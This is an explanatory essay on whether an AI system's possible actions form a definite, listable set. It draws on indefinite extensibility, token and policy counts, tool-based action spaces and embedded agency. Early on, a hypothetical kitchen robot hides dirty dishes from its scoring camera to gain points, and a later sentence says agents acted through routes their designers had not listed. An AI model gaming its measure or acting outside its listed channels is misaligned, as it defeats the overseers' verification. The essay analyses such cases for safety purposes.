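# Can an AI's possible actions all be listed? Fixed outputs and physical limits as replies to indefinite extensibility

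## What does it mean to say that an AI's possible actions can never all be listed?

People who design artificial intelligence (AI) systems or check their safety often write statements about everything a system could do, such as the rule "choose the action with the highest score among all actions" or the guarantee "every action the system can take is safe". Each statement depends on some collection of actions for "all" or "every" to cover. According to an argument from the philosophy of mathematics, applied to agents, no such collection can be complete, because an agent gains a further option by grasping what its options are. There are two replies in defence of a settled collection. The output reply starts from the fact that everything a system does leaves it through a fixed interface, and the physical reply starts from the limits that physics places on computation.

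### Quantifiers, domains and a kitchen robot

Logicians call words such as "all", "every" and "some" quantifiers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014), interpreting a sentence that contains a quantifier requires specifying a domain (the things the quantifier ranges over) and which of those things each predicate is true of. A predicate is the condition, such as "is safe", that the sentence applies to each member of the domain.

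A kitchen robot might have a menu of four items: wash the dishes, sweep the floor, wipe the table and wait. In the sentence "every item on the menu is safe", the quantifier is "every", the domain is the four items and the predicate is "is safe". The designer also gives the robot an objective, a formal statement of what it is to maximise. In this example, the objective is a cleanliness score, with 7 points for washing, 5 for sweeping, 4 for wiping and 0 for waiting, so the robot washes the dishes. A verifier (a person or program that tries to prove that a system meets a stated condition) can check all four items and confirm that none breaks anything.

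Suppose the designer overlooked that the robot can also push the dirty dishes into a cupboard, out of view of the camera that measures cleanliness. Doing this earns 9 points. Nobody made a mistake about the four items on the list, but washing is no longer the best of all the robot's actions, and the verifier has proved nothing about what happens to the plates in the cupboard. The scoring rule and the meaning of "safe" are the same as before, and the only change is that the domain includes one more action.

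Much of the dispute depends on whether "action" means an output or an act. An output is a symbol, a command or a string of them that a system emits through its interface. A chatbot emits a string of tokens, the word fragments in the model's vocabulary; a robot emits a series of motor commands; and a software agent emits a series of API calls, which are requests to other programs. The interface, with its fixed stock of symbols or commands, is the output channel. An act is what the system does in the world by emitting an output in a particular situation. The same output can therefore be a different act in a different situation. The command "open gripper" puts a cup down when the robot's hand is resting on a table, but smashes it when the hand is a metre above a stone floor.

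Formal models usually stipulate the domain. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, the modeller specifies a finite set of states, a finite set of actions (the action space), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an output for every history of inputs. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) point out that the traditional model assumes that the decision maker knows all the states and actions, which is often false in practice. Their example is a person playing a video game without knowing all the moves it allows.

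### Dummett's definition and the case of the ordinals

An unaware player might be missing some entries from a complete list. The stronger claim, that no complete list exists, goes back to the British philosopher Michael Dummett. Van Atten (2026), in *On distance and proximity between Dummett and Brouwer*, compares two of Dummett's definitions. In 1963 Dummett called a concept indefinitely extensible if any definite characterisation of it can be naturally extended to take in more, following some general principle and typically by reference to the earlier characterisation. His 1993 definition concerned collections. Anyone who has a definite conception of some totality of a concept's instances can use it to "characterize a larger totality" that also contains only instances of the concept. A concept is therefore indefinitely extensible when any definite totality of its instances, meaning a collection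 whose membership is fixed once and for all, gives us the means to specify a further instance.

Dummett took the idea from Bertrand Russell, who in 1906 traced the paradoxes of set theory to a common cause, which he called "self-reproductive processes and classes". These involve properties for which, given any class of things that have the property, one can define a new thing that also has it. Any attempt to collect everything that has such a property therefore produces one more thing that has it.

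*Kinds of concepts* (2011) uses prime numbers as an easy first case. If we multiply together the primes in any finite set, add one and factorise the result, we get at least one prime that was not in the set. From 2, 3 and 5 we get 31, which is prime. From 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 we get 30,031, which is 59 times 509. This is a problem only for a finitist, someone who accepts no infinite collections. Everyone else can speak of the infinite set of all primes, to which the procedure does not apply.

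With ordinal numbers, going infinite is no escape. An ordinal measures the length of a well-ordering, which is an arrangement in which every non-empty selection of items has a first one. The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), is the length of that whole series, and ω+1 is the length of the series with one more item placed after all the others. The philosopher Wright (2018), in *What Was Frege’s Mistake?*, gives the extension step by step:

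1. Let O be any definite collection of ordinals.
2. Let O′ be the collection of every ordinal smaller than or equal to some member of O.
3. The members of O′, in order of size, form a well-ordering, so O′ has a length. Call it γ. It is an ordinal.
4. Put one more item at the end of O′. The new length, γ′, is γ+1, and it is an ordinal that does not belong to O.

If O is {0, 2, 5}, then O′ is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, γ is 6 and γ′ is 7. If O is the series of all finite ordinals, then O′ is the same series, γ is ω and γ′ is ω+1. The last step holds in general because every ordinal is the length of the series of ordinals below it. If γ′ were in O, then O′ would contain γ′ and everything below it, which would make O′ longer than γ′, but its length is only γ.

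Now let O be the collection of all ordinals. The recipe then yields an ordinal that is not among the ordinals. This contradiction is the Burali-Forti paradox. Dummett accepted the recipe but denied that there is a definite totality of all ordinals. He held that any definite totality must be "so circumscribed as to forswear comprehensiveness". Wright allows that someone could instead challenge the principles of set theory on which the steps rely.

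### Why "definite totality" is the disputed phrase

The definition depends on the word "definite", which Dummett never explained independently. It seems to mean "not indefinitely extensible", which would make the definition circular. Wright shows that we can't delete the word either. If any totality may serve as the starting point, we can start with all the sets there are, and no larger totality of sets exists, so the concept of set fails the test. If we allow only starting points that leave something out, every concept passes. Even "spoon in this drawer" would pass, since any incomplete collection of those spoons can be extended by another, even though there are only so many of them.

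A blunter objection is that it is hard to see how a totality could fail to be definite. A person's idea of which things are in question may be hazy without the things themselves being hazy. Uzquiano (2015), in *Varieties of Indefinite Extensibility*, avoids talk of definite totalities and speaks of "some objects" in the plural, on the assumption that any objects whatever make up a definite totality. The thesis about sets then becomes that, whichever sets we take, there is a set that is not one of them. This is clearer, but it contradicts the ordinary principle that for any condition there are some things which are all and only the things that meet it.

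Crosilla and Linnebo, in *Definiteness in early set theory*, distinguish two senses of "definite". A condition is definite if it either applies or fails to apply to any given object, while a collection is definite if someone has marked out the totality of its members. The ordinals are definite in the first sense but, if Dummett is right, not in the second. The same might be true of an AI's actions, with a sharp test for whether something is an action of the system but no definite totality of things that pass it.

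In *Weyl and two kinds of potential domains*, Crosilla and Linnebo (2023) draw an exact criterion for the totality from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, and note that it is very close to one Linnebo proposed in 2018. A concept is properly demarcated if, for every property that each of its instances either has or lacks, either some instance has the property or none does. The simplest example is a concept with finitely many instances, since one could check every one. The four-item menu therefore qualifies, as would any finite stock of outputs, whatever its size.

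Wright (2018), in *How high the sky?*, takes a different route out of the circle and defines extensibility relative to some other property. Call the concept P and the property Π. Then P is indefinitely extensible with respect to Π if there is a function F such that, for any narrower concept Q within P that has Π,

- F(Q) falls under P,
- F(Q) does not fall under Q,
- and Q enlarged by F(Q) still has Π.

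Let P be "natural number", let Π be "finite", and let F pick the successor of the largest member. From {0, 4, 9} we get 10, which is a natural number outside the collection, and {0, 4, 9, 10} is still finite. The definition doesn't use the word "definite". It also shows, as Dummett's wording does not, that some processes of extension come to an end. After infinitely many additions the collection of numbers is no longer finite, so F no longer applies. Wright treats a concept as indefinitely extensible without qualification only where no such stopping point exists. Whether a concept qualifies therefore depends on how long a process one is prepared to recognise. A finitist, for whom there is no ω, will find no stopping point for the natural numbers.

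### The argument about actions

The argument that an AI's actions are indefinitely extensible applies this debate about sets to a new subject, and few authors have written on it directly. The closest philosophical work concerns possibilities. Roberts (2019), in *Modal Expansionism*, argues that the space of possibilities is always open to expansion. A University of Oslo workshop on modality and indefinite extensibility lists several philosophers on that side, and lists Timothy Williamson among those who reject all such arguments. On the AI side, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) describes intelligence as the capacity to build one system of representation after another, with no guarantee of reaching a single complete one. Extending that claim from representations to actions takes a further step.

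Set out in full, the argument about actions runs as follows.

1. An agent can form a concept of the options it has at present.
2. That concept makes a further option available, one that was not among them.
3. The agent can form a concept of the enlarged list too, and so on without end.
4. Therefore no list of the agent's options is final.

Suppose the kitchen robot comes to represent "wash, sweep, wipe, wait" as a list of what it can do. It can then show the list to its owner and do whatever the owner picks, which a robot with the same four routines and no concept of them could not do. The menu now has five items, and the robot can offer those five. (A diagonal construction, which defines an item so as to differ from every entry on a list, gives a more exact recipe.)

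The second round is less convincing than the first. A sceptic will say that offering a list of five is the same option as offering a list of four, and it is not obvious who is right. The analogy with ordinals is weakest here. Crosilla and Linnebo report that Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, required a well-defined collection to have both a test for membership and a settled answer to whether any two of its elements are equal. Ordinals meet that requirement, but there is no agreed rule for when two actions are the same, so it is hard to say whether a supposedly new action is new.

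The conclusion is also stronger than the claim that the list can grow, because it adds that the growth could never be complete. Linnebo and Shapiro (2019), in *Actual and Potential Infinity*, state the difference precisely in terms of possibility, using Aristotle's view of the natural numbers. On that view, necessarily, every number there is could have a successor, but it is impossible for every number to have one already. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily" and ◊ for "possibly", these claims are □∀m◊∃n Succ(m, n) and ¬◊∀m∃n Succ(m, n). The argument about actions needs a counterpart of each. Experience with agents that learn new skills supports the first, but the second has to come from premise 3.

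### What each reply denies

The output reply denies premise 2. Its defenders grant that the robot may now do something it has never done, but showing a list to the owner consists of display and motor commands, and the output channel always permitted that sequence. If the robot has ten commands and can emit at most five in a row, it has 111,110 possible outputs both before and after it acquires a concept. The second of Wright's three conditions therefore fails, because the supposedly new item was already in the collection.

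Halpern and colleagues come close to this position. They distinguish a space of potential actions from the typically small part of it that is useful. For a video game, the potential actions might be all combinations of key presses, mouse movements and eye movements in front of the webcam. For someone trying to prove a theorem, they might be a set of English texts, since any proof technique can in principle be described in English. A first-time player may not know that eye movements do anything, and on finding out discovers an action that was available from the start. Their formal model likewise has a fixed set of actions, a special "explore" action, and a probability of discovering something new that depends on how many actions remain undiscovered. That number makes sense only if the full set is definite, even if the decision maker does not know its size. But they also remark that the space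 of potential actions may change as the decision maker becomes more sophisticated, and they leave that space out of the formal model. The paper is therefore the best illustration of the output reply, but it also raises a doubt that the reply has to overcome.

The physical reply denies premise 3. Its defenders can accept that each new concept brings a really new option, but they argue that the process must stop because forming a concept takes memory and time, and a physical system has a finite amount of both. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contains a version of the underlying claim: in a model of an agent, the sets of actions and observations can be no larger than a certain finite number, and the programs that model the agent can use no more bits of memory than the base-two logarithm of that number. By Wright's test, the third condition fails at some stage, as it does for the natural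 numbers, but for a physical agent it would fail after finitely many steps rather than at ω. The reply implies that there will be a last list but doesn't identify it.

Someone could also accept all four lines of the argument and still hold that "all actions" has a settled meaning. The argument rules this out only if a quantifier needs a definite totality to range over. Harding (2025), in *Paradoxes of Infinity and Beyond*, traces forms of this assumption to Cantor and Dummett and names the philosopher Richard Cartwright as its chief opponent. Cartwright holds that certain objects can exist without there being a set, or anything like a set, that has them as members. On this view, "every action the system can take is safe" may be plainly true or plainly false even though no list of the actions is final. The guarantee would then be meaningful, but a verifier would still have no final list of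 actions to check.

The third question is whether a list would help if one of the replies is right and the domain is definite. This is separate from the other two questions because a definite collection may not be surveyable. A collection is surveyable if it is small or regular enough for some real reasoner to check every member, singly or in groups. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, in a notebook entry that van Atten dates to about 1905, inferred that certain mathematical constructions were "not surveyable" from the fact that their number was never finished. A finished collection can be unsurveyable too. Halpern and colleagues observe that most humanoid robots have more than 20 degrees of freedom, so designers can program a few basic movements by hand but cannot in practice do so for general tasks such as walking over uneven rocks. If each of 20 joints had only ten positions, there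 would be 10<sup>20</sup> postures, and a verifier checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years. It might do better by treating postures in groups, for instance with one proof for all those in which the robot's weight stays over its feet. We cannot infer from the finite number of postures whether the ones that matter fall into such groups.

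## Do an AI's tokens, motor commands or API calls form one fixed set?

The output reply works only if the agent's set of possible outputs stays the same whatever the agent learns. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, usually assume that there is such a set, and Majeed (2021) defends the assumption in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent has different actions available at different times, we can pool them all and say that the agent always chooses from the pool, although at any given moment some of the actions do nothing or bring a penalty. Majeed compares the pool to a person's limb movements, which are the same in every situation even though few of them count as moves in a particular activity. For example, a chess player can shuffle both feet during a game, but this normally doesn't affect the game.

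The comparison with a child learning chess puts the reply in its strongest form. Before learning the rules, the child could already make the hand movements used to castle a king, and learning the rules only gave the child a reason to make them. In the same way, the kitchen robot could already have displayed the list it shows its owner before it had a reason to.

Majeed also accounts for waiting by allowing a "no-action" action, which counts as taken whenever the agent does nothing. "Open the gripper in two seconds" therefore needs no entry of its own in a list of motor commands. If the robot sends ten commands a second, the instruction becomes twenty no-actions followed by "open gripper", all of which are on the list.

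The pooling step, however, assumes that all the sets of options come from one source. This holds for a person because one body with a fixed number of joints produces all the movements. If an agent's options grew without end, the pool would be the union of an unending series of sets, and anyone who thinks that actions are indefinitely extensible will deny that there is a completed series to pool. The reply therefore needs an independent reason to think that the sets have one source, and the output channel has to provide that reason.

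### Eight commands as three binary choices

The particular symbols the channel carries hardly matter. In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed and Hutter (2020) recode any finite set of actions as sequences from an alphabet of as few as two symbols. For example, a designer could give each of the kitchen robot's eight motor commands a code of three binary digits.

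| Code | Command | Code | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | drive forward | 100 | raise arm |
| 001 | drive back | 101 | lower arm |
| 010 | turn left | 110 | open gripper |
| 011 | turn right | 111 | close gripper |

To open its gripper, the robot makes three choices:

1. It emits 1, which rules out the four driving commands.
2. It emits 1 again, which rules out the two arm commands.
3. It emits 0, which leaves only "open gripper". The decoder now sends that command to the motors.

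During the first two steps, a buffer between the robot and its motors stores the digits, repeats the last observation and gives a reward of zero, so no command reaches the motors. The only other change is to the discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. A factor of 0.9 per command becomes the cube root of 0.9, about 0.9655, per digit. Majeed and Hutter prove that a policy close to the best in the recoded problem is then also close to the best in the original one. If the robot has only five commands, the designer fills the three spare codes with relabelled copies of the fifth.

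Recoding actions in binary is meant to save memory. In the learning method that Majeed and Hutter study, the upper bound on the number of states an agent needs grows exponentially with the number of actions. After binary recoding, the bound grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of actions.

One alphabet can also serve many tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Actuation* (Catt, Hutter and Veness, 2021) treats every external action as a string of limited length that ends with a stop symbol. The agent emits binary digits, and a decoder borrowed from data compression turns them into an action. The decoder uses a model of which actions are likely, and likely actions get short codes. In the paper's chess example, the model has learned from grandmaster games. After the Ruy Lopez opening, the standard pawn move to a6 takes only two digits, 10, while an illogical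 knight move to h6 takes fifteen. If the model treats all actions as equally likely, the scheme reduces to codes of equal length, like the robot's. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes the result as a single action space for chess moves, the steering and braking of a car, and the programs that a programming agent might write.

These results are good evidence that differences between kinds of action are no obstacle to the output reply. They do not show that the set of outputs is fixed, because the recoding starts from a finite set of actions that someone has already specified. The decoder has to be built for that set, even if the robot has no information about it. If the designer adds a ninth command, "spray water", three binary digits are no longer enough, because they have only eight combinations. The designer has to move to four digits and write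 a new decoder. The alphabet is still 0 and 1, as it would be for any agent, but the set of complete codes has changed. With the decoder of Catt and colleagues, retraining the underlying model can make the same digits produce a different move. A fixed alphabet and a fixed maximum length give a fixed set of strings, but the set of commands is fixed only if the decoder also stays the same.

### How many strings a language model can emit

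For a language model, the alphabet is its vocabulary of tokens. With V tokens there are V<sup>L</sup> strings of length L. A vocabulary of 200,000 gives about 10<sup>5.3</sup> choices for each token, so there are about 10<sup>122</sup> strings of 23 tokens, roughly the length of a long sentence. There are about 10<sup>5,300,000</sup> strings of a million tokens. Written out at 3,000 digits a page, that number would fill nearly 1,800 pages. Including the shorter strings adds about one part in 200,000 to the total.

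The round figure of 200,000 is realistic. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) gives the vocabulary sizes of three current models, and the model card for OpenAI's *gpt oss* gives a fourth.

| Model | Tokens in use | Strings of 23 tokens | Strings of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 130,560 | about 10<sup>118</sup> | about 10<sup>5,116,000</sup> |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 200,061 | about 10<sup>122</sup> | about 10<sup>5,301,000</sup> |
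| gpt-oss | 201,088 | about 10<sup>122</sup> | about 10<sup>5,303,000</sup> |
| Qwen3.8 | 248,077 | about 10<sup>124</sup> | about 10<sup>5,395,000</sup> |

Even a count of tokens depends on what we include. Qwen3.8 has 248,320 rows in its vocabulary, of which 243 are padding, and MiniCPM5-2B has 478 reserved symbols that have no meaning yet. But we get an exact number whether or not we count these.

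The set also leaves out very little. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) explains that many current vocabularies build up from the 256 possible values of a byte, the basic unit in which computers store text, so every string of text has an encoding. If an agent forms a new concept and coins a word for it, the set already contained that word, its definition and any program that uses the concept, provided they fit within the maximum length. A robot with a menu of four routines has no comparable range of outputs, so the output reply is more convincing for language models than for the robot as first described.

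Another advantage of the reply is that outputs, unlike actions, have a clear rule of identity. Two strings are the same if they have the same symbols in the same order. The result depends on whether we compare tokens or text. A model can produce the word "cat" with one token or with three single-byte tokens, which makes two token strings but only one text. The counts in the table are therefore larger than the number of different texts.

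They can also be much larger than the number of strings that a particular system would ever emit. A model that always picks the most probable next token gives one output for each prompt. If its prompts are ten tokens long there are about 10<sup>53</sup> of them, so at most 10<sup>53</sup> of the 10<sup>5,301</sup> strings of a thousand tokens could ever come out. Models that pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, can in principle emit any of the strings. The set that the output reply describes is everything the channel permits, and this is a safe upper limit on what the system will do with it. (How many of these strings physics leaves room for is a separate matter.)

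### Motor commands and API calls

Motor commands can also be counted, even though an arm moves smoothly through infinitely many positions, because the controller sends numbers with limited precision at a limited rate. Suppose an arm has seven joints, each joint takes a 12-bit command, and the controller updates all seven a hundred times a second. Each joint has 4,096 settings, which gives about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> combinations per update and about 10<sup>25,286</sup> command sequences in ten seconds. That is about as many as there are strings of 4,770 tokens.

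A critic could object that this leaves out the arm's real, continuous motion. A defender would answer that the arm's position also depends on friction and load, so it is an effect of the output. Majeed and Hutter point out that we can write a continuous action in binary to any precision. Each extra digit halves the smallest step, and the set remains finite. Majeed says that assuming finite sets is mostly for simplicity and that the results could extend to continuous ones, but adds that any physical implementation of an agent would be finite anyway.

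An API call is a piece of text, so every call a language model could make is already among the strings it can produce. Researchers rarely define the action space that way, though. Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, found that the definition depends on the task. The action space is the set of valid tool calls for agents that use tools, mouse and keyboard actions for agents that operate a screen, and all valid statements in the programming language for agents that write code. The set of valid statements is infinite unless someone limits their length. The set of valid tool calls depends on which tools are connected, so a call to "order_groceries" is valid only if someone has connected a tool with that name.

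### Is the action space settled when developers build the system?

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. The proposal rests on the claim that an agent's possible actions form a well-defined set. Osogami thinks training compute, which regulators often use as a sign of danger, is a poor guide to the risk from agents that do much of their reasoning after training. Rules that refer to the state of the world would be impractical, because nobody can fully define or observe that state in an open-ended environment. "In contrast, the action space is well-defined at development", Osogami writes, and an agent can observe its own actions directly.

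Under the proposal, a developer would submit a description of the permitted actions, a limit on the length of autonomous sequences, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, if there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk, the agent may take T actions in a row. The developer can leave inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, out of the permitted set.

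The claim plausibly describes how developers work, since they choose which tools to connect. But the actions Osogami has in mind are much coarser than tokens, which may be "too fine-grained" to be worth counting. One permitted action might be "generate a document", which covers an enormous number of strings. Osogami also accepts that whether an action is acceptable often depends on when, where and to whom the agent applies it. Osogami says an agent isn't fit for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure the safety of the individual actions in it. That condition makes the claim partly a requirement, because agents would have well-defined action spaces as a result of regulators rejecting the ones that didn't.

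Tools are also the part of the action space that changes fastest. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein 2026) examines 177,436 tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to AI agents. It equates an agent's action space with its tools. For example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, or a browser or code tool with the right credentials.

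Stein collected public MCP servers, the small programs that offer the tools, from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. Filtering reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data (perception), those that analyse it (reasoning) and those that change something outside the agent (action). Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download figures.

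The share of action tools in total use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, made up only 14% of the tools but 45% of the downloads. The share of new servers with signs that AI helped write them also rose, from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. These figures are probably underestimates, because the method detects only clearly labelled traces, such as an AI co-author's name. The download figures are a weaker measure because they count installations rather than calls, miss tools that run remotely, and may mostly show what developers are trying out.

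Despite these limits, the study is strong evidence that the set of tools available to agents isn't fixed at development. A description filed with a regulator would go out of date whenever a user connected another tool. General-purpose tools raise a different problem, because a list with the single entry "run this code" might never change, but a regulator would learn very little from it. Stein also warns that agents that create their own tools would expand the action space without human effort. People still come up with most of these tools, with an AI helping to write the code. But an agent that writes a tool and then calls it is the nearest practical counterpart to an agent that gains an option by grasping the ones it has.

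A defender of the output reply can accept all of this. The model could output the string that calls "order_groceries" before anyone built the tool, though the call would have produced an error message. The string was one of Majeed's invalid actions, and connecting the tool made it valid. Whether the working call is a new act is a separate question. This defence saves the reply only by treating the fixed set as a set of strings, whereas the action space in Osogami's filings and Stein's figures is at the level of tools.

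### Changes to the channel itself

Strings are more stable than tools, but developers can also change the vocabulary of tokens that produces them. According to OpenAI, the gpt-oss tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) adds new tokens for a chat format to the vocabulary used by earlier models such as GPT-4o. Developers can also replace most of a vocabulary. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), researchers cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 rows to 384, keeping the 256 single bytes and the special symbols that its chat format depends on. Text that used to take one token now takes about four.

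The new model can emit almost none of the original model's token strings, yet it can still write any text the original could. This suggests that the defender should define both the fixed set and the length limit in bytes. A limit of 4,000 symbols would mean something quite different for the two models, since 4,000 of the original tokens correspond to about 16,000 bytes. Using bytes doesn't deal with the chat-format tokens, which are control symbols rather than pieces of text, so adding a new one does enlarge the alphabet.

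Longer outputs are less of a threat to the idea of a fixed set. Its defender can start with the set of all finite strings, which still covers every output if a developer raises the limit from a thousand tokens to a million. That set is infinite, but it is as definite as the set of natural numbers, so only a finitist has reason to object. Similarly, Majeed notes that an agent with finitely many actions and observations has infinitely many possible histories if the interaction never stops.

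New actuators are the hardest case. Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot fits a second arm, with its own wiring to the processor. The commands for that arm are not among the robot's original outputs. It is better to treat the robot with two arms as a new system with its own fixed set of outputs. Pooling the outputs of every actuator the robot might ever have would assume what the defender is trying to prove, because "every possible actuator" is no clearer than "all actions". But if the robot with two arms is a new system, a proof about every output of the old robot doesn't cover it, and a verifier has to start again after each upgrade.

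How the new part is connected also matters. If the robot orders a second arm over its radio link and steers it over the same link, everything the arm does still comes from strings that the original channel permitted. The output reply holds however much the agent grows in this way, even if the agent arranges the growth itself, but it fails when the agent gains a second output channel that doesn't pass through the first.

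### Where does the agent stop and the world begin?

So far we have assumed that a line separates the agent from the world, and that outputs are whatever crosses it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that this is often false for real agents. They contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy plays "real life", and is part of the world she is trying to change. They say that agents like Emmy "do not have well-defined i/o channels" (input and output channels).

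One of Demski and Garrabrant's reasons is that an environment much larger than the agent might contain copies of it. If two copies run the same code and have had the same experiences, they will make the same choice. They write that whether the agent then controls one output or two depends on "how you draw the boundary around 'yourself'".

The difficulty also arises without copies. The kitchen robot's motors hum, and the hum sometimes wakes the owner. If the designer draws the line at the motor commands, the hum is a side effect of an output, but if the line is at the robot's outer casing, the hum is itself an output, and it is missing from the table of eight codes. The same question arises with memory in software agents. The classification in Stein's study includes tools that agents use to manage their own memory, so an agent's note to itself may go out through the same tool interface as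 an email. One designer could treat the note as part of the agent's thinking, and another as something the agent does to the world.

Majeed's framework avoids the problem by stipulating that the agent and the environment affect each other only through a defined interface. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead start from an agent that is part of its environment and work out when such an interface exists. One of their example environments is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world consists of cells that store its internal state, cells that serve as inputs and cells that serve as outputs.

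Suppose the internal state occupies a block of three cells by three. The block's next state depends on those nine cells and the ring of sixteen around them. Its state after two steps depends on the same nine cells and the forty nearest cells outside the block. Lewandowski and colleagues call these surrounding cells the boundary. They prove that if, for some number of steps, the boundary consists of exactly the agent's input cells, then the agent is equivalent to a policy that receives observations and emits actions in an ordinary decision process. Emmy can then be modelled as if she were Alexei. If the modeller counts only ten of the sixteen cells in the ring as inputs, the model leaves out the other six cells' effect on the agent, and the result doesn't apply.

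This answers part of the objection. The modeller chooses where to draw the line, but whether it cleanly separates the machine from the outside world depends on how the world works. However, the condition in the proof concerns what affects the machine, while the output reply concerns what the machine affects. In the definition that Lewandowski and colleagues use, the modeller simply names the output cells. For a physical machine, someone would have to show that it affects the outside world only through its named outputs, or at least that any other effects don't matter for the purpose at hand.

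A designer who says that everything the kitchen robot does goes through eight commands is making a claim of this kind, and it could be wrong. In 2026, AI agents did act through routes that their designers had not listed. A designer who finds such a route can correct the description of the channel by adding it, as one might add the loudness of the hum. This makes the list longer, but it doesn't support the argument that actions are indefinitely extensible. The hum was waking the owner before anyone listed it, so the first list was incomplete from the start, and the robot didn't create the missing item by forming a new concept.

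## Can a new action always be built from a complete list of outputs?

The argument that actions are indefinitely extensible needs a method for turning any complete list of options into an option that is not on it. Showing the menu to the robot's owner was only a loose example. Cantor published an exact method in 1891, now called the diagonal construction. We write each item on the list as a row of digits, then form a new row by taking the first digit of the first row, the second digit of the second row, and so on, and changing each one. The new row differs from the first row in its first digit, from the second row in its second digit, and so on for as many rows as the diagonal reaches.

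### Eight strings and three columns

The codes for the kitchen robot's eight commands make a complete list of the three-digit binary strings. The digits on the diagonal are in bold.

1. **0**00
2. 0**0**1
3. 01**0**
4. 011
5. 100
6. 101
7. 110
8. 111

The diagonal is 000, and changing each digit gives 111. That string differs from the first three rows, but it is the eighth row, "close gripper". Reordering the list doesn't produce a new string either. If the list starts with 111, 110 and 101, the construction gives 000, "drive forward", which is now further down.

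The diagonal construction fails because it ensures a difference from only one row per column, and a complete list has more rows than columns. An alphabet of k symbols (at least two) gives k<sup>n</sup> strings of length n, but the construction ensures a difference from only n of them. For a language model with a limit of a million tokens, we can construct a string that differs from each of any million strings we choose, but the complete list is far longer and already contains that string.

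We could add columns by putting five zeros after each of the robot's codes. The diagonal then reaches all eight rows, and the construction gives 11111111, which is missing from the list. But the robot's decoder takes three digits at a time, so 11111111 is not one of its codes. If the designer allowed eight-digit codes, there would be 256 of them, and a diagonal through them all would need 256 columns.

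The set of all finite strings already covers every such extension. If we list its members in order of length, add endless zeros to each and apply the construction to the whole list, the result is an infinite string, which no system could finish emitting.

### 128 policies and seven decision points

A supporter of the argument may answer that strings are the wrong things to list. When the robot shows its owner the menu and does whatever the owner picks, what is new is its policy, the way its outputs depend on its inputs.

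Suppose the robot has two outputs, wash (1) and wait (0), and two inputs, dirty (D) and clean (C). It runs for three steps, choosing an output at the start, after its first input, and after its second. The possible input histories when it chooses are the empty one, D, C, DD, DC, CD and CC. A policy assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of these seven histories, so there are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 policies.

The histories leave out the robot's own past outputs. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains that this loses nothing, because an agent that follows a fixed rule can work out its past outputs from its inputs. Including past outputs would give 21 histories and 2<sup>21</sup>, or 2,097,152, ways to assign an output to each, but many of these would differ only at histories that can't occur under the policy itself.

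Here are seven of the 128 policies, again with the diagonal in bold.

| Policy | Start | D | C | DD | DC | CD | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wash | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wash if the last input was D | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wash if the last input was C | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wash at the start only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
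| Wash at the start and if the last input was D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Wash once D has occurred | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

Changing the digits on the diagonal gives 1011101, a policy that is not in the table. It is odd because the robot washes after "clean" and waits after "dirty", but washes after "dirty" twice in a row. It is number 93 if we number all 128 policies from 0 to 127 by reading their digits as binary numbers. The construction always produces a policy missing from a list of seven or fewer, but a list of all 128 has 121 rows that the diagonal doesn't reach.

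Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, give the general formula. With k outputs, m inputs (at least two) and n steps, there are N = (m<sup>n</sup> − 1)/(m − 1) decision points and k<sup>N</sup> policies. With two outputs and two inputs, the numbers grow as follows.

| Steps | Decision points | Policies |
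|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10<sup>307</sup> |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10<sup>315,653</sup> |

Each extra step squares the number of policies and doubles the result. To make a four-step policy, we choose a first output, a three-step policy to follow after D and another to follow after C, so there are 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 four-step policies. The diagonal therefore reaches a smaller share of the list as the number of steps grows.

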